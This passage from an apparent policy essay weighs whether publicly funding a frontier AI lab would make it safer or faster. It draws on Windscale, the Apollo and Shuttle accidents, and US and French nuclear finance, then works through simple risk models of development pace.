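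Lenders might expect more help for a larger company. Maskin and Xu cite the 1998 rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, as an example of a soft budget in a market economy. The Federal Reserve organised that rescue, but the fund's own banks supplied the money. Officials could likewise press Google and Amazon to support Anthropic. Maskin and Xu also argue that debt no longer disciplines managers who can renegotiate it when they can't pay.

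Some House Democrats want to rule out a rescue in advance. Their draft resolution would have Congress refuse extra money to companies or financial institutions that fail because of AI losses and help "all harmed Americans instead", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. But a resolution can't bind Congress in a later crisis, when its members may find a rescue cheaper than a collapse. Congress therefore faces the same commitment problem as the funder in Dewatripont and Maskin's model.

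Governments may also help companies without appropriating money. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) borrow law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules or tax relief. They count as covert bailouts both a bill that would speed up permitting for energy projects and lighter federal rules for some data-centre debt. This stretches the word "bailout", since faster permits would help healthy companies as well as failing ones.

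Their example most relevant to safety is from 12 November 2026, when the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think this would protect AI developers after attacks like the one on Hugging Face. If they are right, a private lab would pay less for the harm it caused. By Shavell's reasoning, it would then have less reason to prevent that harm.

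## Deadlines and safety in state programmes

According to Claim A, a lab that doesn't need revenue would take fewer safety shortcuts. Taxpayers funded Britain's first large nuclear reactors and NASA's crewed spacecraft, so these programmes had much less need for revenue. Both still had serious accidents, and official inquiries investigated the causes.

### How a date reaches the person who signs

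Suppose a President announces that a state lab will finish a new model by 1 July. The lab's director has no customers to lose, but she needs next year's appropriation, and a missed date would give legislators a reason to cut it. She schedules six weeks for testing. Training then runs two weeks late, and because the deadline doesn't move, the testers have only four weeks left.

One tester gets an odd result that may mean nothing. To get the two weeks back, she would have to convince her manager, who would have to convince the director, who would have to tell the White House. If she signs off instead, probably nothing will go wrong. Nobody has told her to skip anything, and the President doesn't know her test exists.

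A sales target would put her in much the same position. The people above her would fear losing income instead of political support, but she would still have four weeks.

A military need can act as a deadline, and it may also lead officials to use equipment for jobs its designers never considered. A shrinking budget takes away the spare staff and time that could be used to deal with unexpected problems. If the lab in the example also lost a third of its testers, those who remained would get less done in four weeks than the full team could in three.

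The risk can grow even when no one accepts much of it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle, describes how managers accept small risks to save time or money until they no longer know the total. If ten managers each accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, together they add about one chance in a hundred.

### Windscale, 1957

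The British government built two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale in north-west England to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Their graphite cores stored up energy as they ran, and operators periodically released it by heating the core, a process called annealing. On 8 October 1957, during one such release, they heated Pile No. 1 a second time. Fuel in the core caught fire, and radioactive material escaped through the chimney before they put the fire out with water.

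By then Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb, and ministers feared that an international ban on tests might come first. According to Today I Found Out's *The Windscale Nuclear Disaster* (2013), a popular account, officials ordered the piles to produce tritium for bombs although nobody had designed them for it. Workers altered a component that helped cool the fuel. Parts of the core then overheated in ways the temperature sensors couldn't detect.

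When Members of Parliament asked for an independent inquiry, the Prime Minister replied that the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, had already appointed a committee with his approval (Hansard, 1957). The committee's chairman, Sir William Penney, was in charge of designing Britain's bombs. He sat with the deputy director of the Authority's research centre and two professors of engineering, according to The National Archives. Their task was to investigate the cause of the accident and the response to it, but not why the government needed bomb material so quickly.

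The committee mainly blamed the second heating. It thought the operators had applied it too soon and too fast, and that the instruments were in the wrong places for that job. So the inquiry didn't establish that the bomb programme caused the fire. A link is plausible, because the need for tritium led to the changes in the fuel, but the case for it comes from later accounts. The government withheld the full report until 1988.

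It isn't clear whether anyone warned against those changes and lost the argument. The best-known warning at Windscale came from the physicist Sir John Cockcroft, who insisted on fitting filters at the top of the chimneys and got his way. Critics mocked the filters as an expensive delay and called them "Cockcroft's Follies", but they trapped roughly 90% of the escaping radioactive material, according to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*. Even a hurried military programme could pay for a precaution when a sufficiently senior scientist demanded it.

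### Apollo 1, 1967

President Kennedy promised in 1961 that Americans would reach the Moon before the end of the decade. At the time, NASA had 15 minutes of experience with human space flight. On 27 January 1967, with less than three years left, three astronauts rehearsed a countdown inside a sealed Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at slightly above normal air pressure. A fire broke out, and all three men died before anyone could open the hatch.

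NASA had considered the test safe because the rocket had no fuel in it. *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, quotes the review board's finding that the organisations responsible for the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous". The launch centre had therefore not set up the precautions it used for hazardous tests. NASA and its contractor had also not closely limited the flammable material in the cabin, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968).

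In 1966 an executive at General Electric, a NASA contractor, wrote to warn the manager of the spacecraft programme about the danger of fire in pure oxygen. NASA kept using it because its earlier spacecraft had all used pure oxygen and none had caught fire.

The Apollo 204 Review Board thought an electrical fault had probably started the fire. It criticised the spacecraft's design and workmanship but didn't attribute the flaws to the Moon deadline. Most of its members worked for NASA, and many reporters doubted that the full story would come out, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, another history of the programme. The board worried that readers would take its list of defects as an indictment of the whole programme. Outsiders might have asked harder questions about the schedule. Still, the deadline may have mattered less than false confidence in a practice that had worked on every earlier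 flight.

### Twenty months without a crewed flight

NASA reviewed the whole Apollo programme and its management, including every deficiency the board had noted, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA Response to Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* (1968). It could have repaired the wiring and tried again within a few months, but its engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and put nitrogen in the cabin air while the spacecraft was on the ground. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968, about 20 months after the fire.

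Congress was still funding Apollo generously, so NASA could keep its staff and contractors throughout the pause. While some engineers rebuilt the spacecraft, others tested the Moon rocket, which wasn't ready to carry people in early 1967 anyway. The pause therefore delayed the programme by much less than 20 months. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

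NASA could afford its 20-month pause because it had ample funds, but a rich company could have waited just as long. A company with $1 billion in the bank that spent $100 million a month would have run out of money halfway through unless it had other income. Anthropic, however, had about $235 billion after its November listing, and 20 months of computing at its third-quarter rate would cost about $67 billion.

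NASA kept its deadline after the pause. In December 1968 it sent three astronauts around the Moon on the second crewed Apollo flight, the first to carry people on the Moon rocket. The lander was late, and American officials thought a Soviet crew might get there first. Because the flight went well, the decision is rarely cited as reckless.

### Challenger, 1986

NASA promised that the Space Shuttle would make space flight cheap and routine. One early plan called for a mission every week. In 1985 the agency flew nine missions and still expected to reach 24 a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, found that even nine flights had strained the programme, and that it probably couldn't have managed the 15 planned for 1986.

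A tight budget made it harder for the shuttle programme to meet its deadlines safely. In October 1985 the programme said it needed $285.3 million for spare parts and related support, but it received $83.3 million less. Delaying $11.2 million of purchases for a year would have cost $32.8 million over the following two years. Technicians took parts from one shuttle to get another ready, including 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight. Many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more.

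Flights also followed each other too quickly for NASA to learn from them. The agency held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, an inspection of that shuttle's booster rockets found erosion in one of the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping through the joints.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C). The night was going to be far colder, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold O-rings wouldn't seal properly. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it to accommodate a major customer, over their own engineers' objections. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion. The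 next morning a booster joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know that Thiokol had originally advised against launching or that its engineers were still opposed. It concluded that the officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

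The inquiry took sworn testimony from everyone with a key role and found no sign that anybody outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day. It did find that the need to meet customers' launch dates "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". Both findings can be true, because managers already knew that every delay would push back later flights and could feel pressure to launch without any word from the White House.

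Challenger is a poor test of Claim A because the Shuttle programme was under some revenue pressure. NASA charged companies to launch satellites, and Congress and the White House wanted its prices to compete with those of foreign rockets. Thiokol, a private contractor, also had a contract to protect. A state AI lab that relied on private contractors could face similar pressure.

### Columbia, 2003

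After Challenger, President Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites. By 2003 the Shuttle therefore had much less commercial revenue to protect, but the other pressures on it had grown.

The Shuttle's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The space station kept exceeding its budget, and from 1994 the White House budget office made NASA cover the overruns from its human space flight budget, which funded only one other large programme, the Shuttle. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the station.

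In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at the launch site, wrote to President Clinton objecting to plans to save money by ending a system in which a government team and a contractor's team checked each other's work. He called this the biggest threat to crew safety since Challenger. A report had described the Shuttle as "mature" and recommended less government oversight. NASA's own safety advisory panel criticised it, but NASA accepted the report's advice and moved much of the work to a single contractor. In 2002 the agency also cut its five-year plan for Shuttle upgrades from $1.84 billion to $1.22 billion, partly because ordinary operations were costing more.

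The fixed date came from the space station programme. In 2001 the station was $4 billion over its projected budget. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy head of the White House budget office, told Congress that NASA would have to build a smaller station properly before anyone considered a larger one. That November the President nominated him to run NASA. Shuttle managers calculated that they could launch Node 2, the section that would complete the American part of the smaller station, by 19 February 2004, which was realistic when they chose the date.

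By the late summer of 2002, technical problems and other delays had used up most of the spare time, but the Node 2 launch date hadn't changed. Meeting it would take ten flights in less than 16 months. Programme managers briefed O'Keefe every month, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with how many days of margin were left. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

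Staff at lower levels looked for ways to save days. They planned to work through holidays, reduced some testing at the launch site and did more tasks in parallel. Seven flight controllers worked on Columbia's last mission without current certification. In December managers estimated that Node 2 would probably launch one or two months late, but they kept February as the target.

During these same months, NASA was dealing with a recurring fault. Insulating foam had been breaking off the Shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the vehicle since the early flights, although the design rules didn't allow it. In October 2002, a piece from one part of the tank struck a booster. Whenever NASA had noticed foam loss from that part before, it had classed it as an anomaly. This time managers gave it a less serious label and set a deadline for explaining it that fell after the next launch.

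Before that launch, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area wouldn't shed foam again. The accident investigators later put the rate of foam loss from that area at about one flight in ten. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to both shuttle disasters. The phrase means that people gradually start treating a fault as normal because it keeps happening without a catastrophe. A tight schedule makes this more tempting, since stopping to find the cause takes time.

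On 16 January 2003 foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them and didn't ask the crew to inspect the damage. After a similar strike in 1988, mission control had told another crew to inspect their shuttle.

Linda Ham, who led the management team for the flight, reviewed the argument NASA had used to keep flying after October and called it "lousy". But most of her questions were about whether the foam strike would delay the next mission, for which she was also responsible. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

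Senior NASA managers told investigators they had put no undue pressure on anyone to meet the February date. Workers disagreed, and most of the evidence supported them. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded only that NASA's commitment to the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam strikes in October and January.

The Board was similarly cautious about whether the budgets had made the Shuttle unsafe, and saw no straightforward answer. A 1994 analysis had called the early cuts healthy, and officials in Congress and the White House thought they were providing enough money. But the Board did find that by 2003 the programme had too little margin for error.

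NASA would have lost its credibility with the people who funded it if it had missed the date, much as a listed company loses credibility with investors when it misses a profit forecast. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that only just met such forecasts. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The investigators wanted a separate engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them, so that people working to a launch date couldn't waive the rules.

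### Paying for delay before and after an accident

The three American cases allow a rough comparison of money and delay. The budgets are for the whole of NASA, in 2002 dollars.

| | Apollo 1 | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's budget | $24.7 billion (1965) | $11.6 billion (1985) | $14.9 billion (2002) |
| Target | Moon landing by the end of 1969 | 24 flights a year by 1990 | Node 2 launch by 19 February 2004 |
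| Pause in the programme's crewed flights | about 20 months | 32 months | about 30 months |

Apollo-era NASA had about twice as much money as NASA in 1985, but its pause was the shortest. Recovery from Challenger cost the United States $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. A private launch company that had lost its vehicle, its commercial customers and nearly three years of flights would probably have closed. The government paid for a long pause even when the programme's ordinary budget was tight.

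NASA was much less willing to stop briefly before an accident. Spending a few months finding out why foam kept breaking off would have delayed flights far less than the 30 months on the ground did. But NASA would have had to explain that delay to the White House without an accident to justify it, and the people who could have studied the problem were busy preparing the next flight. Apollo had more staff and money to spare, which helped once NASA had accepted that its spacecraft was dangerous but hadn't led it to act on the warning about oxygen before the fire.

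These comparisons can't support a much stronger conclusion, because all four cases are famous for ending badly. The comparisons leave out state programmes that met a hard deadline safely and private firms that had accidents under similar pressure. The evidence linking the accidents to deadlines is also uneven. It is strongest for Columbia, though even there the inquiry said only that there may have been a link, and weakest for Windscale and Apollo 1, where inquiries staffed largely by insiders didn't blame the timetable.

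The cases show that engineers can take shortcuts even when nobody needs the revenue, so the second step of Claim A doesn't guarantee the third. But we can't tell from them whether a state AI lab would take more shortcuts than OpenAI or Anthropic. To find out, we would have to compare public and private organisations that ran the same technology for years, including those where nothing went wrong.

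## Nuclear power in the United States and France under different finance

Nuclear power comes close to that comparison. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the United States and France both built dozens of large reactors, and France started with an American design licensed from Westinghouse. Most American reactors belonged to private utilities that raised money from investors. In France, a single state-owned company, Électricité de France (EDF), built them all with borrowed money and the government's backing.

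Reactors share two features with frontier AI. The owner pays for a reactor years before it earns anything, and a bad accident could do more harm than the owner can pay for.

### How each country paid

Private American utilities sold shares and bonds to build reactors, then recovered the cost from customers at prices set by state commissions. The commissions generally didn't let utilities charge for a reactor until it was producing electricity. Until then, a utility could record a return on the money it had invested, but it couldn't use that return to pay bills.

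In 1965 private utilities got about 30% of the money they needed from outside investors. By 1980 that share had risen to 53%, or about $22 billion that year for power plants of all kinds, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer responded to the 1973 oil crisis with a plan to build 13 nuclear plants in two years, according to EDF's *L'énergie des Français depuis 80 ans*. EDF borrowed heavily, much of it abroad and with state guarantees. Its debt, unadjusted for inflation, passed 100 billion francs around 1980 and reached about 230 billion by the end of the decade. In the early 1980s, EDF owed nearly twice its annual sales. The debt figures come from Grubler's *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), later published in a journal as *The costs of the French nuclear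 scale-up* (2010).

The table combines the Energy Information Administration's counts, Grubler's figures and a licence count from GAO, Congress's auditor. The French column leaves out a few older and experimental reactors.

| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors ordered | 251 by the end of 1982 | 58 |
| Cancelled | 100 by the end of 1982 | None after construction began |
| Completed | 110 licensed by the end of 1988 | 58 by 2000 |
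| Average construction time | 108 months | 76 months |
| Yearly rise in building costs, after inflation | 10–15% | 5–6% (disputed) |

### The American rush and retreat

American utilities ordered 107 reactors between 1972 and 1974, nearly twice as many as France built in its whole programme. The United States had about four times as many people, but it still ordered reactors faster per head than France did under the Messmer plan. The larger surge in orders therefore came in the country that relied mainly on private finance, but utilities there ordered only 13 reactors in the next four years and none between 1979 and 1982.

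U.S. utilities were already pulling back from nuclear power by late 1974. They postponed about half of their nuclear projects in the second half of that year, as their finances worsened and they expected less demand, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982. They cancelled 52 of these before 1979, so the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 can't explain those. But utilities hadn't started building any of those 52, whereas they had started building 18 of the 48 they cancelled later. The accident may have contributed to the cancellation of some partly built plants, because regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and added new requirements.

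Utilities cited lower demand forecasts for 52 of the 100 cancellations and a shortage of capital for 44, often giving both reasons for the same reactor. They cited a shortage of capital alone for only five. The Energy Information Administration found that the industry's accounts were consistent with a shortage of capital, although companies may prefer to blame the markets for their own mistakes. The share of sampled utilities with bond ratings high enough to attract most large investors fell from 89% in 1965 to 37% in 1980.

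U.S. utilities could still sell shares in 1980, but only for about 70% of book value. For each dollar a utility raised this way to build a reactor, its existing owners had to give new shareholders a claim on about $1.43 of assets. This gave managers a good reason to build less.

Cancelling a reactor could also bring in cash. A utility that kept building might wait years for any income, but if it cancelled, the state commission usually let it recover its past spending through higher prices. In the refinancing model, by contrast, finishing a project looks cheaper than stopping it.

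Customers and taxpayers paid most of the roughly $10 billion that utilities had spent on the 100 cancelled reactors. These private companies therefore escaped most of the losses from their past mistakes, even though they faced fairly strict limits on funding for new construction.

### A public builder loses its lenders

The best-documented refusal by investors stopped a public agency, the Washington Public Power Supply System, which built power stations for publicly owned utilities in the Pacific Northwest. It planned five reactors. Eighty-eight utilities signed take-or-pay contracts for numbers 4 and 5, promising to pay even if the agency never finished them. AI labs now sign similar contracts for computing.

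The power agency first estimated that the two reactors would cost $2.25 billion, according to the *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) by the SEC, which regulates American financial markets. Construction began in 1976 and 1977, and the power agency sold bonds 14 times over four years to pay for it.

Managers kept the budgets "tight but attainable" because they feared that a generous budget would encourage people to spend it. The budgets they adopted for the five reactors in the summer of 1980 had only a 20% chance of being enough, according to the agency's own analysis. That November a quick review put the extra cost at $4.4 billion. The managing director rejected that estimate and approved an increase of $1.38 billion. The agency never disclosed the larger figure to investors.

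Lenders had begun to worry in 1979. The agency had to pay more interest than other issuers of high-yielding bonds, and insurance companies became less important buyers. Funds that sold small shares to the public bought more, because the high interest helped them compete for customers. From early 1980 only one group of banks bid at each bond sale. The two main rating agencies kept the bonds in the A range throughout.

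In May 1981 the agency announced that the two reactors would cost almost $12 billion. Its banks said they could sell more bonds only if the 88 utilities started paying half the interest. Electricity demand was also growing more slowly than forecast, and major participants refused to pay unless the rest of the region shared the cost. The agency stopped construction and abandoned both reactors in January 1982.

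By then it had borrowed $2.25 billion, with one reactor 16% complete and the other 11%. The bond market did stop the project, which saved more than $9 billion, but only after investors had lent the full amount originally budgeted for both reactors.

Better information might have stopped it sooner. American law exempted municipal bonds from the rules that give underwriters of company shares a strong reason to check a prospectus. An AI lab that sold shares to the public would not be exempt, so its investors should be harder to mislead.

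The default came later and had a different cause. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that utilities responsible for more than 68% of the agency's costs on the two reactors had never had the legal power to sign the contracts. Other rulings released the remaining utilities from their contracts. Lawyers often brought a test case before bonds backed by an unusual contract were sold, but the agency's lawyers hadn't, according to the SEC Historical Society. In July the agency defaulted on the whole $2.25 billion. Bonds that had cost $5,000 in March 1981 sold for as little as $700, according to Time's *Whoops! A $2 Billion Blunder*.

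### The same builder with federal backing

The agency was building reactors 1, 2 and 3 in the same years. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal body that sells power from dams, had in effect agreed to repay the bonds for these three reactors from its own revenue. Investors bought $6.2 billion of the bonds, almost twice as much per reactor as for numbers 4 and 5. Some of the difference is because reactors 1, 2 and 3 had started earlier.

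Federal backing protected the lenders, but the agency finished only one of the three reactors. It indefinitely postponed reactor 1, which was 60% complete and had cost $2.1 billion, according to OTA, a research office of Congress. The Congressional Research Service (1984) discussed whether Congress should pay to finish reactor 3. Bonneville kept paying the bondholders for all three. The Los Angeles Times' *WPPSS Plans New $450-Million Bond Offering* (1989) reported that the agency was preparing to sell another $450 million of bonds to refinance debt on the two unfinished reactors, while some claims from the default were still unsettled.

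Lenders treated the five projects differently depending on who had promised to repay the debt and whether that promise was good. Ownership can't explain the difference, because the same public agency owned all five. The agency survived and still supplies electricity as Energy Northwest, according to Martorelli (2022).

Bonneville was also stricter about costs than the bondholders. It had to set its own prices years ahead, so it pressed for budgets with at least an even chance of covering the costs. A guarantor that expects to pay may supervise a project better than thousands of lenders who rely on a credit rating.

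The Tennessee Valley Authority, another federal body, had no trouble raising capital, according to the Energy Information Administration. It still cancelled four reactors in 1982 because it had overestimated demand. In 1984 it cancelled four more, on which it had already spent at least $2.4 billion. Finishing two of those would have cost $6.5 billion, according to Power Magazine. Easy borrowing may have helped the authority start too many reactors, but it didn't prevent the authority from cancelling them. Had it finished them, its customers, rather than Congress, would have had to pay for power they didn't need.

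### Why France kept building

French planners also overestimated electricity demand. In 1973 they expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used about 430. EDF cut its future orders in the early 1980s but finished every reactor it had begun. A government review concluded that France needed no new reactors to meet demand. It still recommended ordering some to preserve the industry and its skills, a purpose for which a private utility would have had trouble selling shares.

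France built more reactors than it needed to meet its own demand. It came to export about 77 terawatt-hours a year, roughly the output of 11 of its 58 reactors. EDF promoted electric heating, which builders installed in two-thirds of new homes, and ran many reactors below full power when demand was low.

A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, nevertheless called the programme a good decision. It credited the programme with 25 billion francs a year in exports by EDF and the nuclear industry, and with a much smaller national energy bill. France had neighbours that would buy its surplus electricity, and its reactors could run for decades. An AI data centre built too early has less time to find customers before its chips become outdated.

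Grubler estimated that the last French reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per unit of capacity as the first, after adjusting for inflation. He had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he divided EDF's annual construction spending among the reactors it was building that year. In 2012 the French national audit office published construction costs that allowed a better calculation. Escobar Rangel and Leveque (2015) used them in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* and found that earlier studies had exaggerated the increase. Larger reactors did cost more, but EDF got better at building reactors of the same size and type.

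EDF tried hard to keep its reactor designs the same. Its former head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that when an engineer had a clever idea, the company saved it for the next series and left the current one unchanged. The first 34 reactors followed a proven American design and took an average of 63 to 67 months to build, depending on the series. The last four had a new French design and took 126 months. This fits Qian and Xu's theory that central funders do better with familiar technology than with new ideas.

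EDF's next reactor, at Flamanville, went much worse. EDF expected to build it in 54 months for €3.2 billion, but it took 17 years and cost more than €23 billion, according to ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025). State backing can keep a project going without speeding it up.

### How much of the difference was finance?

Finance probably explains little of the gap in construction times. American plants took about five years to build before Three Mile Island and 12 years after it, according to RenewEconomy's *French disconnection*. The first French reactors also took a little over five years. So the two countries built at a similar speed until American regulators started asking for more changes, although early American reactors were often smaller.

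Organisation also affected costs. In the United States, 64 utilities owned the 110 licensed plants, which made it harder to apply lessons from one site at the next. France had one buyer, one main reactor supplier and stable rules. A private monopoly might have achieved some of the same savings.

Finance better explains why France finished reactors it no longer needed while American utilities cancelled theirs. Both countries had overestimated demand, and interest rates rose both in the United States and on the international markets where EDF borrowed. But American utilities could use coal instead. According to the Energy Information Administration, by 1982 new nuclear plants had a clear cost advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states. France had little cheap coal and had just learned how much it depended on foreign oil, so even a private French utility might have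 kept building reactors longer than an American one.

### Whether the faster programme was less safe

France has had no accident like Three Mile Island at any of these 58 reactors, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each reactor had a one-in-5,000 chance of melting down in any year, there would be a 79% chance that none of the 58 melted down over 20 years. If the annual risk were twice as high, that chance would still be 63%.

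France's oversight of its reactors gives more reason for concern. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which French nuclear regulators acted independently of the government and the industry. British ministers had similarly trusted insiders after the Windscale fire. American regulators were independent enough of the utilities to halt new operating licences for ten months, which the utilities resented.

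Building many identical reactors has mixed effects on safety. Operators can learn from one another, and engineers can apply the same repair everywhere, but builders may repeat a design mistake. The last French series had hot and cold pipes too close together, which caused a serious leak in 1998 and forced EDF to change the design.

American finance may have created its own danger, because a private utility earned no cash from a reactor until it was running and so had a reason to hurry through the final tests. These figures don't show whether utilities did so. Judging which programme was safer would require comparable records of smaller faults in both countries.

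### From reactors to AI

The comparison supports a narrower version of Claim B. A state lab with government-guaranteed debts would probably keep expanding for longer after demand fell short of expectations. It wouldn't necessarily start with bolder plans. American utilities ordered more reactors in three years than France built in three decades, although they later cancelled many of those orders. A state lab that had to borrow without a guarantee could also lose its lenders, as the Washington agency did. The utilities in Schneier and Sanders's plan might face the same risk, because they would raise their own capital for data centres.

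Reactors are a poor guide to how extra scaling affects AI safety. The tenth reactor in a French series was much like the first, so engineers already knew most of its dangers, and France could build quickly and learn as it went. But an AI lab scales to build something it hasn't built before, and a model trained with ten times as much computing power may have abilities that no earlier model had.

France also was not racing anyone, whereas a state AI lab might be racing China. If EDF had stopped for a year to investigate a fault, it would have lost money, but no foreign utility would have gained a military advantage.

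## When public funding would lower the risk and when it would raise it

A lab takes on new dangers each time it trains a more capable model. Public money would make each of those models safer if Claim A is right, and would lead the lab to build them faster if Claim B is right. We can compare these effects with a simple mathematical model, but its numbers are only illustrative because nobody knows the real chance of an accident.

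### How much extra speed would cancel the gain

If a lab builds n new generations of models in a period, and each has an independent chance p of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a private lab takes four steps in four years, each with a 2% risk, for a total risk of about 7.8%. A state lab takes half as many safety shortcuts, which we assume halves the risk per step to 1%, but it also moves twice as fast. It takes eight steps in the same four years, for a total risk of about 7.7%, so public funding barely changes the total.

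When the risk per step, p, is small, the total risk over n steps is close to n times p. Public funding therefore lowers the total risk only if the pace ratio (the state lab's steps divided by the private lab's) times the same ratio for risk per step is below one. In this example, the state lab takes twice as many steps at half the risk per step, so the total risk is about the same.

A more modest improvement in safety would leave less room for extra speed. If revenue pressure raised an AI lab's accident risk by the 12% that Caskey and Ozel found for workplace injuries, removing it would lower the risk per step from 2% to about 1.8%. Moving 12% faster would cancel that benefit, and would put the lab only about six months ahead after four years. An Apollo-sized budget spent entirely on one lab's chips in 2026 would have put that lab about eight months ahead. Revenue pressure may affect AI accidents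 much more than workplace injuries, in which case the lab could speed up more before it lost the benefit.

### If the same models arrive anyway

Stopping the count after four years favours the slower lab, which hasn't yet reached steps five to eight. If it takes them later at the same 2% risk per step, its total risk for all eight is 14.9%, compared with 7.7% for the state lab. Speed then matters only if it makes each step more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. If halving the preparation time doubled the state lab's risk per step to 2%, its total risk would equal the slower lab's.

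*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this trade-off more fully. In the model, three labs develop AI from when it can automate software engineering until it surpasses the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as a scenario and also tries 25%.

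The model includes the danger from training a stronger model, which depends on how far its abilities advance, and the danger from having a dangerous model in use, which builds up every month. Slower development adds months of the second danger but also gives safety researchers time to learn things that protect every later model. In Gan's calibration, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at each later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

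On balance, a month's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, or from 25% to just under 24% in the milder scenario. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would raise the risk, because its only effect would be to expose the labs to danger for longer. So the safety case for Claim B depends on researchers making good use of the extra time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) question whether slower growth is safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", because some dangerous technology already exists, and growth brings solutions and makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a related argument, that advanced AI might arrive before other dangerous technologies and spare us some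 of their risks. It objects that people would have less time to learn to control the AI, which could cancel the benefit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument has an exception that could apply to a state lab. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they say faster growth raises the risk of the transition itself if danger rises proportionally faster than the rate of experimentation. Suppose a project takes 12 months and carries a 1% risk each month, for a total of 11%. If doubling the pace tripled the monthly risk, the project would take six months and carry a total risk of 17%. A lab whose testers couldn't keep up might be in that position. Also, the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concerns acceleration across all sectors, whereas a state AI lab would speed up one dangerous technology.

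Gan's equations also give a break-even point, though the paper doesn't report one. Suppose public funding let safety research progress 25% faster. If the lab's other research didn't speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But if the lab also had about 2.4 times as much computing for that other research, it would finish in about 13.5 months and the chance would return to 75%. Merging the five largest American labs at the end of 2025 would have given the new lab about 3.5 times OpenAI's computing. The true break-even point is probably higher than 2.4, because Gan's model leaves out any benefit safety researchers would get from more chips.

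### If rivals keep going

The overall risk depends on every lab's pace. Suppose three private labs each take four steps, with a 2% risk of an accident at each step. The chance of at least one accident is 21.5%. If the government took over one lab and halved both its pace and its risk per step, the combined risk would still be 16.6%.

Gan finds a similar limit. If one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the others slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Binding all three to that pace would lower it to 6%. A careful state lab therefore achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit any lab's pace.

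*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm has gone beyond what safety knowledge can handle. A state lab's caution would then reduce the danger only while the lab was in the lead. If it stopped with a three-month lead, a rival that didn't slow down would reach the same level three months later. For the same reason, a state lab that was behind could speed up without adding danger until it overtook the leader, unless the leader sped up in response.

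### Four cases

Which claim matters more depends largely on whether finance limits scaling and whether political deadlines replace revenue pressure. The table uses the first example, in which the private lab's risk was 7.8%. It assumes that lifting a financial limit would double the pace and that removing pressure would halve the risk per step.

| Does finance limit scaling? | Do political deadlines replace revenue pressure? | State lab's steps and risk per step | Total risk | Which claim wins? |
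|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8 at 2% | 14.9% | Claim B |
| Yes | No | 8 at 1% | 7.7% | Both hold and cancel out |
| No | Yes | 4 at 2% | 7.8% | Neither |
| No | No | 4 at 1% | 3.9% | Claim A |

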